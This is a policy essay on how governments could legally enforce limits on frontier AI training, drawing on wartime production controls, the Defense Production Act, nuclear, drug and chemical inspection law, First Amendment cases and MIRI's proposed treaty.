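In 1997 Britain created a special tribunal for immigration cases involving national security. Lawyers with security clearance, called special advocates, see the secret evidence and argue against the government in closed hearings on behalf of the person concerned. One member of the panel usually has experience of intelligence work. In July 2002 the tribunal ruled that the Belmarsh detentions discriminated against foreigners. An ordinary appeals court overturned the ruling, but more than two years later the highest court agreed with the tribunal.

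Once special advocates have seen the secret evidence, they generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to explain it. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders must at least learn enough about the allegations to answer them. That standard would be easier to meet in most disputes about AI, because the government can tell a company about a flaw in its own model without exposing a spy. The company also needs to know about the flaw to fix it.

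American judges can appoint their own experts, although they rarely do. In 1996 a federal judge set up a panel of four scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants caused disease. The panel took two years and found no good evidence that they did. Checking an AI model can be much quicker. Anthropic finished comparing Fable 5 with other models before the June shutdown ended, and a neutral laboratory could have done the same for a judge. Finding neutral experts might be harder, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies or own shares in them.

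The secret US court that approves intelligence surveillance has had outside advisers with security clearance since 2015, and they can include specialists in communications technology. An AI law could set up a similar group of advisers in advance, so that judges don't have to look for experts during a crisis.

Court review helps only if someone sues, and Anthropic had good commercial reasons not to challenge the June shutdown. Congress could instead require the government to go to court. A federal judge's emergency restraining order, issued without hearing the other side, generally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and Congress could apply the same rule to an order that shuts down a model. Officials could still act at once, but under that rule Lutnick would have had to justify the June order to a judge by the 26th.

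A judge might still get the answer wrong, and some mistakes can't be undone. If the evidence looks doubtful, the judge could let the company restore customers' access, which the government can cut off again, but still forbid it to publish the weights, because nobody can take them back once they are published.

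## Wartime limits on civilian production

Court rulings usually deal with one order at a time. The Second World War is a better test of whether a democracy can dismantle a whole system of control, because the US and Britain directed their industries for years and then had to decide when to stop.

### Stopping the car industry

American factories made about 3.8 million cars in 1941. In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to run the war economy, and officials told the car companies to stop making civilian cars. The last ones left the assembly lines in February, and in 1943 the industry made 139 cars. The government rationed about half a million unsold cars to doctors, the police and other essential users.

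The Board worked at first through limitation orders, which capped or banned production of particular civilian goods. These orders covered refrigerators, typewriters, bicycles and metal toys, and one restricted the length of women's skirts. Another type of order barred the use of iron and steel in more than 400 products. Each order needed definitions, exemptions and people to check on factories, and the Board grew to about 20,000 employees.

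Its legal authority came from a 1940 law meant to speed up naval shipbuilding. Congress widened this law in 1941, and again in the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, so that the president could allocate any scarce material. The 1942 version was due to expire at the end of 1944, but Congress renewed it several times. By the spring of 1947 it covered only a short list of materials.

The car companies had resisted production cuts in 1941, when sales were booming. After Pearl Harbor they had much less reason to resist, because the government paid them to build aircraft engines, tanks and trucks, about $29 billion worth by the end of the war. Car production restarted in July 1945, before Japan had surrendered, and by 1949 the industry had broken its old production record.

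### Three metals instead of thousands of products

The Board's main problem was too many military orders for too little metal, and banning products one by one did not solve it. At first, officials gave each contract a priority rating from A-1 downwards, and factories had to fill the highest-rated orders first. But no official wanted to be blamed for a late delivery, so nearly everything got an A-1. The government split A-1 into ten grades and then added ratings above it, up to AAA. An AI limit that exempts essential national security work could have the same problem, because every agency would call its own project essential.

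A second scheme required manufacturers to report their contracts and stocks for a long list of materials, and the Board decided what each could buy. It didn't have enough staff to do this. In November 1942 the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how it worked:

1. Government departments that needed metal, such as the Army and the Navy, told the Board how much they wanted. A civilian supply office did the same for the home economy.
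2. The Board compared the total with the expected supply.
3. A committee gave each department an allotment, and the department had to cut its programmes to fit.
4. The department divided its allotment among its main contractors and gave each an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.
5. Contractors passed the numbers on to their subcontractors along with their orders.
6. The numbers eventually reached the metal mills, which shipped the metal and reported the shipments to the Board.

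Seven departments and agencies took part at first, and fourteen were taking part by the time the plan was in full operation in July 1943 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Companies that sold standard parts to everyone got their allotments directly from the Board. Cheating was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 (nearly $200,000 in today's money), a year in prison or both.

In the last quarter of 1943 the departments asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, about 27% more than the expected supply. The Board allotted 16.9 million, still 10% more than the expected supply, perhaps to push the mills to produce more. Nobody had to set a limit on toaster production, because a toaster company without an allotment number would find it hard to get steel.

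Proposals to control AI chips rely on the same logic, since inspectors would watch a few factories and their big customers instead of everyone who writes software. The Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices and rationed goods in shops, is an example of the alternative, policing a large number of people and businesses. It needed around 60,000 paid staff and more than 200,000 volunteers. Marshall Clinard, a sociologist who had worked there, later estimated that it had imposed a serious penalty on about one American business in fifteen.

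Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to deserve the credit historians long gave it for winning the production war. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Metal was also getting easier to find. In the third quarter of 1943, government departments passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had been allotted, and copper production had already peaked because orders were falling.

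This weakens the plan as a precedent for enforcement. A ration ticket that people don't bother to use is not worth forging, so the plan faced few determined cheats. AI chips, by contrast, are valuable enough that smugglers may have moved hundreds of thousands of them into China.

Steel also differs from chips in that factories use it up. A manufacturer that could get no more steel would have to stop production within weeks or months, but an AI developer that can get no more chips can keep using the ones it has. About 0.5% of existing chips, or 96,000 H100s, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. Controlling the supply of new chips would slow the growth of AI, but to stop a developer, a government has to control how that developer uses the chips it already owns.

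### Closing the gold mines

The War Production Board considered gold useless to the war, so it gave gold mines the lowest priority for machinery. By March 1942 they could buy nothing new, but they kept operating with the equipment they had. Copper mines were short of skilled miners, so on 8 October 1942 the Board ordered every "nonessential" gold mine to close under Limitation Order L-208.

The Supreme Court's later opinion, on FindLaw, reprints the order. Owners had to stop digging new ore within seven days and end all other work except basic maintenance within 60 days. Mines that had produced 1,200 tons of ore or less in 1941 could stay open if they kept below 100 tons a month. Owners had to keep records for two years and show them to inspectors. Anyone who deliberately broke the order faced a fine or prison, and the Board could cut them off from controlled materials. Owners facing exceptional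 hardship could appeal, but only by writing to the Board.

The order mostly failed to move gold miners to the copper mines. The Board revoked it on 30 June 1945. Many gold mines never reopened, partly because the official gold price stayed at $35 an ounce while wages and other costs rose. The US mined about 150 tonnes of gold in 1940 and half as much in 1950. The car industry recovered fully from a ban of about three and a half years, but a shorter ban permanently shrank gold mining.

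### What owners could claim in court

The mine owners wanted compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the government estimated that it might owe them $30 million to $60 million. The first owners sued in 1950, after the order had ended. In 1956 a federal claims court ruled for six companies, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). The justices held that the government had not taken the mines, because it never occupied or used them. It had only regulated them temporarily, and the owners' losses were a side effect.

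Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, calling L-208 the only order of the war that, by its terms, shut down a lawful and productive industry at severe cost. He argued that the government had got everything it wanted from the mines, so it should pay whether or not officials had taken physical possession of them.

If a court followed this ruling, the government would probably owe AI companies nothing for temporarily banning large training runs, as long as it let them keep their chips. A permanent ban might require the government to compensate owners of buildings that have no other use. But the Supreme Court said in 1992 that owners of movable property, which would include chips, should expect that new regulations might make it worthless.

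The lower court's judges also disagreed about whether the Board had the power to close a mine. In a dissent in the U.S. Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, Chief Judge Jones conceded that no statute allowed the Board to order a closure. He would still have ruled for the government, because the Board could lawfully forbid the mines to use critical materials, and that would have closed them anyway. A government with the power to allocate chips could likewise use it to close an AI laboratory, even if Congress had never authorized closures.

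Under the Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942, a business that thought a price limit was unlawful had 60 days to protest to the price administrator. It could then go to a special court in Washington, which could not suspend the limit while it considered the case. No other court could hear the objection. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, had not protested. When prosecutors charged him with selling beef above the limit, the trial judge would not let him argue that the limit was invalid.

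The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Yakus v. United States* (1944) by 6 to 3. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that Congress could choose this procedure because the alternative was runaway wartime inflation. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented, writing that Congress can keep a court from hearing a case but cannot have it convict someone while barring it from considering whether the rule is constitutional.

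A law on AI training could copy this arrangement with good reason, since judges across the country would otherwise reach different answers about the same technical threshold. But an engineer could then go to prison for exceeding a threshold that the trial judge was not allowed to examine. Rutledge's objection would be much easier to meet if defendants could still challenge the rule at trial when they had no real chance to do so earlier.

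### How the controls ended

Japan announced its surrender in August 1945. Within days the War Production Board revoked more than 200 orders, and President Truman closed it in November. A successor agency handled the remaining shortages until 1947.

| Control | Began | Ended | Time after Japan's surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gold mine closures | October 1942 | June 1945 | Ended before |
| US ban on civilian cars | February 1942 | July 1945 | Ended before |
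| US Controlled Materials Plan | April 1943 | September 1945 | 1 month |
| US controls on most prices | 1942 | November 1946 | 15 months |
| US sugar rationing | 1942 | June 1947 | 22 months |
| British clothes rationing | June 1941 | March 1949 | 3.5 years |
| British petrol rationing | September 1939 | May 1950 | Almost 5 years |
| British identity cards | September 1939 | February 1952 | 6.5 years |
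| British meat rationing | 1940 | July 1954 | Almost 9 years |

The controls on factories ended quickly, partly because both the companies and the Board wanted them gone. Price controls were harder to end because many voters still liked them. In June 1946 Congress passed a renewal so weak that Truman vetoed it, and the controls lapsed. Consumer prices rose about 6% in July. Congress then restored the controls, but when officials set new limits on meat prices, farmers kept their cattle off the market and butchers' shops ran out of meat. Truman ended price controls on meat in October. After his party lost the November elections, he ended nearly all the others.

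Britain took longer to lift its wartime controls because it was short of dollars to pay for imports, and the Labour government also saw some controls as a fair way to share scarce goods. It even rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which Britain had not done during the war.

Identity cards had a weaker justification. Parliament introduced them in 1939 for conscription, rationing and population statistics, and by 1950 officials were using the register for 39 purposes. In December 1950 a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding in London and asked for his card. Willcock refused and argued in court that the 1939 law had lapsed when the war ended.

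In *Willcock v. Muckle* (1951) the judges ruled against Willcock because the government had never issued the formal order that would end the wartime identity card law. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, said the police should not routinely demand the cards, since this turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers. The Conservatives won the election that October and abolished the cards four months later.

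The law included a condition for ending it, but ministers decided whether to meet that condition, so the emergency lasted on paper for as long as they found it useful. The growth from three purposes to 39 also shows that registers can gain uses beyond their original ones. Tax inspectors, export officials and the police would be tempted to use a register of chip owners unless the law limited its use.

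### Higgs's ratchet

Robert Higgs's ratchet thesis, set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), is that government grows in a crisis and does not fully shrink afterwards. He attributed this partly to beliefs, because people get used to emergency measures and the courts have by then approved them. Officials also keep the methods and reuse them. When Roosevelt tried to organise industry during the Depression, he copied the boards of the First World War and chose someone who had worked in that system to run the effort.

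Tax and spending figures partly support Higgs's thesis. About 4 million Americans owed federal income tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did in 1945. Employers began withholding the tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to 43% in 1944. It fell to 11% in 1948, which seems to count against the thesis, but rose to about 20% by 1953 because of the Korean War and the arms race with the Soviet Union.

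Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its public spending grew from about 10% of output in 1913 to about 60% in 1980, roughly twice the American share. Rich democracies probably would have built large governments without the wars. Higgs could reply that he cares mainly about how much authority a government has over people's decisions, which spending doesn't measure well. But the US also gave up most of the authority it gained in wartime, and by 1950 carmakers no longer needed the War Production Board's permission to build cars.

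The controls that survived generally had defenders. New York's strictest rent controls descend from a federal rent freeze of 1943, and tenants have fought to keep them ever since. The most relevant surviving controls are those on exports. In July 1940, Congress passed a law letting the president restrict exports. It renewed the law after the war and replaced it in 1949 with another that was also supposed to be temporary. The Export Control Reform Act, which Lutnick used against Anthropic in June 2026, descends from the 1949 law.

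Even after an AI limit was no longer needed, the largest developers might defend it if the licensing system kept out new competitors. Officials who relied on the chip register for other work probably would too.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act less than three months after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, restoring many of the government's powers from the Second World War. Time reported that the revived Controlled Materials Plan would start on 1 July, this time only for defence production, and that civilian companies would have to compete for the remaining metal.

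The US Defense Production Act has had an expiry date from the beginning. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of its seven parts expire in 1953. These covered seizing property, fixing prices and wages, settling labour disputes and controlling consumer and property loans. Congress has renewed the other three at least 53 times, and they let the president put government orders first, allocate materials and subsidise production.

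The Defense Production Act's harshest powers ended within three years, but its milder ones have lasted for 76. Renewals have not kept the milder powers to their original purpose. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of "national defense" until the Act became a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. In October 2026 President Trump used the Act to boost oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). The same week, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money from the Act going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

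In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden also used the Act to make AI developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a year later his defence secretary threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to provide its services.

Letting the Act lapse has done little to restrain presidents. It expired in October 1990, while American troops were gathering for the Gulf War, and was not renewed until August 1991. President George H. W. Bush told officials to use older laws to put military orders first. The Act lapsed again in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few provisions never expire, including one that bars wage and price controls unless Congress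 authorises them.

Congress has again extended the Defense Production Act, this time to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The extension was a small item in a stopgap spending bill that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act will lapse next Friday unless Congress extends it again. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would renew it for five years with changes.

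An amendment submitted in June to the House Rules Committee (2026) would stop presidents from using the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year. The president could extend the controls by up to 180 days after telling Congress why that was essential. Under such a rule, a president could use the Act to ration AI chips for about 18 months but would then need a new law. That would give the government time to respond to a sudden danger without making a wartime statute the permanent basis for an AI limit.

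### Why an AI limit would be harder to end

People generally know when a war is over, although governments don't always act on it. Ten days after the armistice of November 1918, the US adopted wartime prohibition, which banned the sale of alcohol until the army had demobilised. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1919. Still, demobilisation is visible, and voters in 1946 and 1951 could see that the reason for the controls had weakened. If an AI limit works, nothing visible happens. Supporters will think it prevented a disaster, critics will think there was never any danger, and the absence of a disaster will be consistent with both views. Exit conditions therefore matter much more for limits on AI than they did for limits on car production.

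A second difference is that most companies wanted their side to win the war. Even so, cattle farmers could break the price controls in 1946, once the war was over, by waiting to sell. AI companies are far richer than those farmers and might make a great deal of money by breaking a limit early. Some of them might welcome a rule, but only if they believed it also held back their rivals.

Governments can make companies more willing to comply by offsetting their losses. Car companies lost their civilian customers but got large military contracts, while gold mine owners lost their income and spent years demanding compensation. Britain took a middle course in 1941, when it concentrated civilian industries into fewer factories. The companies that stayed open generally compensated those that closed, so that the closed ones could restart after the war. A limit on training that let AI companies keep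 selling their existing models would treat them more like the car companies, while shutting down their data centres would treat them like the gold mines and give them strong reason to resist.

The War Production Board lasted less than four years, about as long as Carlsmith thinks a coalition could hold back AI with chip controls. Its closure is decent evidence that democracies can give up very broad economic powers after a few years. For a limit that lasts decades, as MIRI's treaty might, the better precedents are powers that stayed in force in peacetime, such as export controls and the Defense Production Act, though their purposes changed over time.

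## Permanent inspection under ordinary law

The United States adopted export controls and the Defense Production Act in response to war or the threat of war. Some equally strict controls come from ordinary laws passed in peacetime, which have no expiry date and have never depended on a declared emergency. Officials have licensed and inspected nuclear plants and drug factories under such laws for more than fifty years, and chemical plants for about twenty-five. If a limit on AI could work the same way, the objection's third claim, that enforcement takes exceptional executive power, would be wrong.

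### Nuclear plants, drug factories and chemical plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids holding plutonium or enriched uranium, or running a reactor, without a licence. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 makes everyone in the legal trade in addictive drugs, from factories to doctors, register with the Drug Enforcement Administration. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, opens civilian chemical plants to international inspectors, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply it in the US.

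| | Nuclear material | Controlled drugs | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence | DEA registration, yearly for factories | Mostly declarations instead of licences |
| Inspection | Resident inspectors at every working power plant | Consent or a warrant, with some exceptions | Consent or a warrant |
| Penalty | Over $300,000 per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison, or life for intent to harm the US | Fines, loss of registration; up to 20 years for illegal sales of the most restricted drugs | Fines for refusing an inspection; up to life for making a weapon, or death if it kills |
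| Appeal | Licensing board, commission, federal appeals court | Administrative judge, head of the DEA, federal appeals court | Administrative judge, federal appeals court |
| Sites | About 55 power plants and over 15,000 other licences | About 2 million registrants, mostly doctors and other prescribers | Several hundred US plants |

The 2,500 to 5,000 sites that may hold large AI systems would make a regime of middling size.

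The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down immediately, much as Commerce Secretary Lutnick shut off two AI models. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant did not restart until 1989. But the commission's rules let the operator of a closed plant demand a hearing and, in the meantime, ask for the order to be lifted on the grounds that the evidence for it is inadequate. Anthropic had neither option when Lutnick shut off the models in June 2026.

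The 1998 chemical law protects owners best. Officials must first ask for consent. If the owner refuses, for any reason or none, they need a warrant from a judge. For a routine visit they can get an administrative warrant, which lets them inspect a business under a regulatory scheme without suspecting a particular crime. Congress wanted to keep the visits from turning into general searches, so inspectors may not look at pricing, personnel or research data, and staff from the environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join them.

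Prosecutors stretched the criminal part of the same law to charge Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover. The victim burned a thumb, and Bond got six years in prison. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant a chemical weapons law to cover such a case. An AI law that defined its crimes this loosely could punish people who had nothing to do with frontier models.

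### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant based on "probable cause", which means good reason to expect evidence of an offence. Routine inspectors have no such reason, because they visit everyone on a list.

Roland Camara, who lived on the ground floor of a building in San Francisco, turned away city housing inspectors three times in November 1963 because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court said he had been entitled to refuse, because without a warrant an occupant cannot tell whether an inspector has authority or how far that authority extends. But the Court also made the warrant easier to get by requiring a city to show only good reason to inspect the area as a whole, not evidence against the particular home.

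The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to businesses in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A workplace-safety inspector had picked Bill Barlow's plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho from a general list, and Barlow sent him away. The government argued that asking for a warrant would give owners time to hide violations. The justices answered that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner, and that most businesses would let inspectors in without one. They said a warrant could rest on a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often to visit each type of business. Workplace-safety inspectors have worked under this rule since, and made about 34,000 visits in 2023.

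There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In 1982 five plainclothes officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant and found stolen cars by checking their identification numbers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search and set three conditions for others like it:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
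2. Inspections without warrants are necessary to make the rules work.
3. The law warns owners to expect inspections and limits when, where and what officials may inspect.

New York had allowed these inspections only since 1979, but the justices treated car junkyards as a new branch of the junk trade, which the city had regulated for at least 140 years.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the exception for closely regulated industries to hotels. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that owners must have a chance to take their objection to a neutral decision-maker before they face a penalty. It noted that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards)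 and wrote that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous".

### Inspecting a data centre

A data-centre company would compare itself with a hotel, whose guests are mostly harmless. The government would compare it with a mine. Few rules apply specifically to data centres today, so a judge would probably side with the company, and a careful law would assume that inspectors need warrants. It could work like this:

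1. Anyone who runs more than a stated number of chips needs a licence.
2. The regulator publishes a plan, for instance four visits a year to every site on random dates.
3. The inspector arrives and asks to come in.
4. If the company refuses, a judge can issue a warrant the same day without hearing the company. In the meantime officials can stop anyone from altering the records.
5. The warrant lists what the inspector may see, such as the chips, the electricity records and the log of jobs.

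Inspecting 5,000 sites four times a year would take 20,000 visits. If companies refused 2% of them, judges would have to issue 400 warrants a year, which is manageable.

A more serious weakness of visits is that a large site can break a limit like MIRI's within hours, so an inspector who comes every three months would have to find the violation in the records. A strict limit would therefore need permanent monitoring, and the four cases offer little guidance on that. Nuclear plants are a better guide, because their operators accept resident inspectors as a condition of the licence. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had to pay farm owners if it required them to let union organisers onto their land, but said that reasonable safety inspections under a licence generally need no compensation, citing nuclear inspections as an example. Government-owned equipment bolted into a private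 building is legally riskier, because the Court ruled in 1982 that even a small cable-television box was a permanent occupation that required payment. Congress could avoid this by making companies buy and own the monitoring equipment.

The bigger gap is in protection for customers. In all these cases the person who objected was the occupant or owner. In a data centre the most sensitive information belongs to the people who rent the chips, and the owner can consent to an inspection without telling them. Customers may have some rights, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's location from the phone company, but that ruling was narrow. Congress could protect customers more reliably by copying the chemical law's list of forbidden data and adding prompts, answers and customers' files. It should also address the risk of abuse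 that *Burger* left open by letting police use what they find in a regulatory inspection to prosecute unrelated crimes.

### Which side of drug enforcement AI would resemble

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares regulating AI chips to regulating Xanax. He separates the direct burden of a rule, such as a higher price, from the indirect burden of enforcing it. Controls on Xanax impose little of either. A month's supply costs $14, and the controls mainly affect doctors and patients, who face paperwork and occasional shortages. The ban on cocaine, by contrast, led to no-knock raids, street searches, sniffer dogs at airports and the growth of violent cartels abroad. Alexander expects chip rules to resemble the Xanax controls because they would apply to a few large companies.

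But the same statute governs both drugs. The law under which inspectors visit Xanax factories originally also let federal agents break into homes without knocking if a judge approved. Congress repealed that provision in 1974, after agents had raided the wrong homes, but local police kept using no-knock raids. In 2019 American police made about 1.5 million drug arrests, nearly nine in ten for possession. Police also searched people on the street for other reasons, mainly to find guns, so drug laws are only partly to blame for those searches.

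Whether enforcement stays in the factory depends on whether people can get what they want legally and whether illegal producers can make it in small workshops. On the first point, AI under a limit resembles Xanax, because most people would still have legal AI models. Companies that want a model above the limit would have no legal source, as with cocaine, but there are few such companies. AI also resembles Xanax on the second point for now, since nobody can make advanced chips in a small workshop. It would become more like cocaine if small groups could train models above the limit on hardware they already own.

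People used to cook methamphetamine at home from a common ingredient in cold medicines, so in 2006 Congress moved those medicines behind the counter. Customers have to show identification and sign a log, and they can buy only a limited amount. Home production fell at first, and Mexican producers supplied much of the market. Twenty years later, customers still have to sign the log. This is a small intrusion on a very large number of people, and ordinary law might impose something similar on buyers of powerful graphics cards.

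The legal side of drug control is also messier than Alexander describes. Most states record each patient's prescriptions by name. Oregon required a court order before police could see its records, but in 2017 a federal appeals court let the DEA demand them with its own subpoena. Monitoring factories also did not stop the opioid crisis. Companies reported their shipments to the DEA, including 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. An AI regulator could likewise have complete records of every chip and still fail to act on them.

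### Nuclear power's lost decades

In 1973 the federal government expected reactors to supply 56% of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%. After 1978 regulators approved no new reactors for construction until 2012, and the first of those, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started commercial operation in 2023, seven years late. Critics of AI limits fear that strict licensing would similarly turn into a ban that nobody voted for.

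Regulation was only one cause. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to tougher rules. Demand for electricity had slowed and interest rates were high. But safety rules also added to costs, partly because plants had to keep radiation as low as "reasonably achievable", a standard that can tighten whenever lower levels become achievable. A law that allowed AI development only when it was "as safe as possible" would have the same flaw.

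This history is reassuring, though, about the risk of tyranny. An industry stalled for more than thirty years while the rest of the economy grew, and no police state appeared. The stall was also reversible by ordinary means. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The comparison is weaker on evasion, because a utility has no reason to build a secret reactor, while an AI company might have a strong reason to train a secret model.

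### Research that is secret from birth

Ordinary law can regulate buildings much more easily than research. Physicists voluntarily imposed the first restrictions on nuclear research. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

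Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, still in force in revised form, information on the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is "restricted data" as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it stays secret until officials decide to release it. Scher and colleagues cite this as the precedent for the research ban in MIRI's proposed treaty. They would have a research division decide, day by day, which AI methods people may share, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the Constitution allows the government to treat private ideas this way.

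The First Amendment protects free speech, and American judges are most hostile to restrictions that block publication in advance, known as "prior restraints". In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

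*United States v. The Progressive* (1979), over an article about the hydrogen bomb, is the only case in which a court has directly applied the born-secret rule to a publisher. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote the article, had no security clearance and worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the rule.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts would treat the classification of AI research and a requirement that the government approve models. They expect judges to treat classification as a prior restraint and to ask for hard evidence of danger. The government had such evidence for hydrogen bombs but does not have it for an AI that escapes control. AI research is also harder to fit into Stewart's test than a bomb design, because a paper that cuts training costs by a tenth does no immediate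 damage, even if fifty such papers would make a limit unenforceable.

Mark and Scher think a 2010 Supreme Court ruling helps the government more. The Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. But that ban covered work coordinated with named groups, while a research ban would stop scientists from discussing the research with anyone.

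### Code, weights and licences

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. US law then classed strong encryption as a weapon, so he needed an export licence to publish the program online. He sued. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and no firm deadline. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000 before the court could rule.

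*Bernstein* is therefore not binding, but other courts have also held that source code has some protection, while letting governments regulate what a program does. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but probably not model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read. If they are right, a ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models has a much better chance in court than a ban on papers about how to train them. Limits on experiments should also fare better, since a rule about how many chips a researcher may use applies whatever idea the researcher is testing.

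Biology is a working example. Laboratories must register to handle the most dangerous pathogens, and the FBI checks their scientists, but the government rarely tries to stop publication. In 2011 it asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. Its advisers changed their minds after further review, and both papers appeared in 2012.

The second policy that Mark and Scher examine, approval before training or release, is easier to defend. If judges treat the approval requirement as a licence to speak, it must set clear standards, ensure prompt decisions, give applicants access to a court and make the government justify any refusal. Lutnick's letter, which cited no published standard, met few of these conditions.

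The voluntary testing scheme that the White House set up in June is hardly better on standards. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement "de facto" licensing and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Nuclear licensing is public, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something closer to it, with published hazard levels for models and permanent examiners inside AI companies, as at nuclear plants and large banks.

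The usual procedures are slow, however. Mark and Scher say the White House can take 90 days to review a major rule, the public then gets up to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Together these steps can take eight months. If research halves the compute needed for a dangerous model in that time, a threshold could be twice as high as it should be on the day it takes effect. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process, but a blanket exemption would remove many of the checks that make nuclear licensing different from a letter like Lutnick's. Congress could instead write into the law a formula that lowers the threshold on a fixed schedule, and let the regulator issue urgent orders as nuclear regulators can, with a hearing immediately afterwards.

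## Enforcement between countries

An American licensing law binds only people and companies that American officials can reach. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer limit would require nearly every country to comply, and Belrose concluded that only an authority strong enough to coerce them all could achieve that.

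The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons offer another model. Governments accept inspections by a small international agency and punish violations themselves. MIRI's draft treaty borrows many of its clauses from these treaties.

### How MIRI's treaty would catch a violation

The US and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later, and a technical body would do the daily work. Enforcement would go roughly like this:

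1. Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster above the 16-chip limit into sites that it has declared. It gives the technical body a register of the chips and updates it every 90 days.
2. Governments look for undeclared sites with satellites, intercepted signals and informants. They must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.
3. A government that suspects a violation can demand an explanation. The other side has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it.
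4. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the council approves, the host has 24 hours to let in a team that both sides have accepted. No country has to accept more than 20 of these a year.
5. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.
6. As a last resort, any member may stop a forbidden project itself by sabotage, seizure or a military strike.

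Inspectors could arrive about a week after the first complaint. That is soon enough to catch a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which would need about a month to break the ban. Much larger clusters could break it in hours but would be hard to hide.

However, the council acts only by consensus, so China and the US could each veto inspections on their own territory. For these two countries, which matter most, the treaty would depend on monitoring at declared sites and on each side's spies.

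### What inspectors may do inside a state

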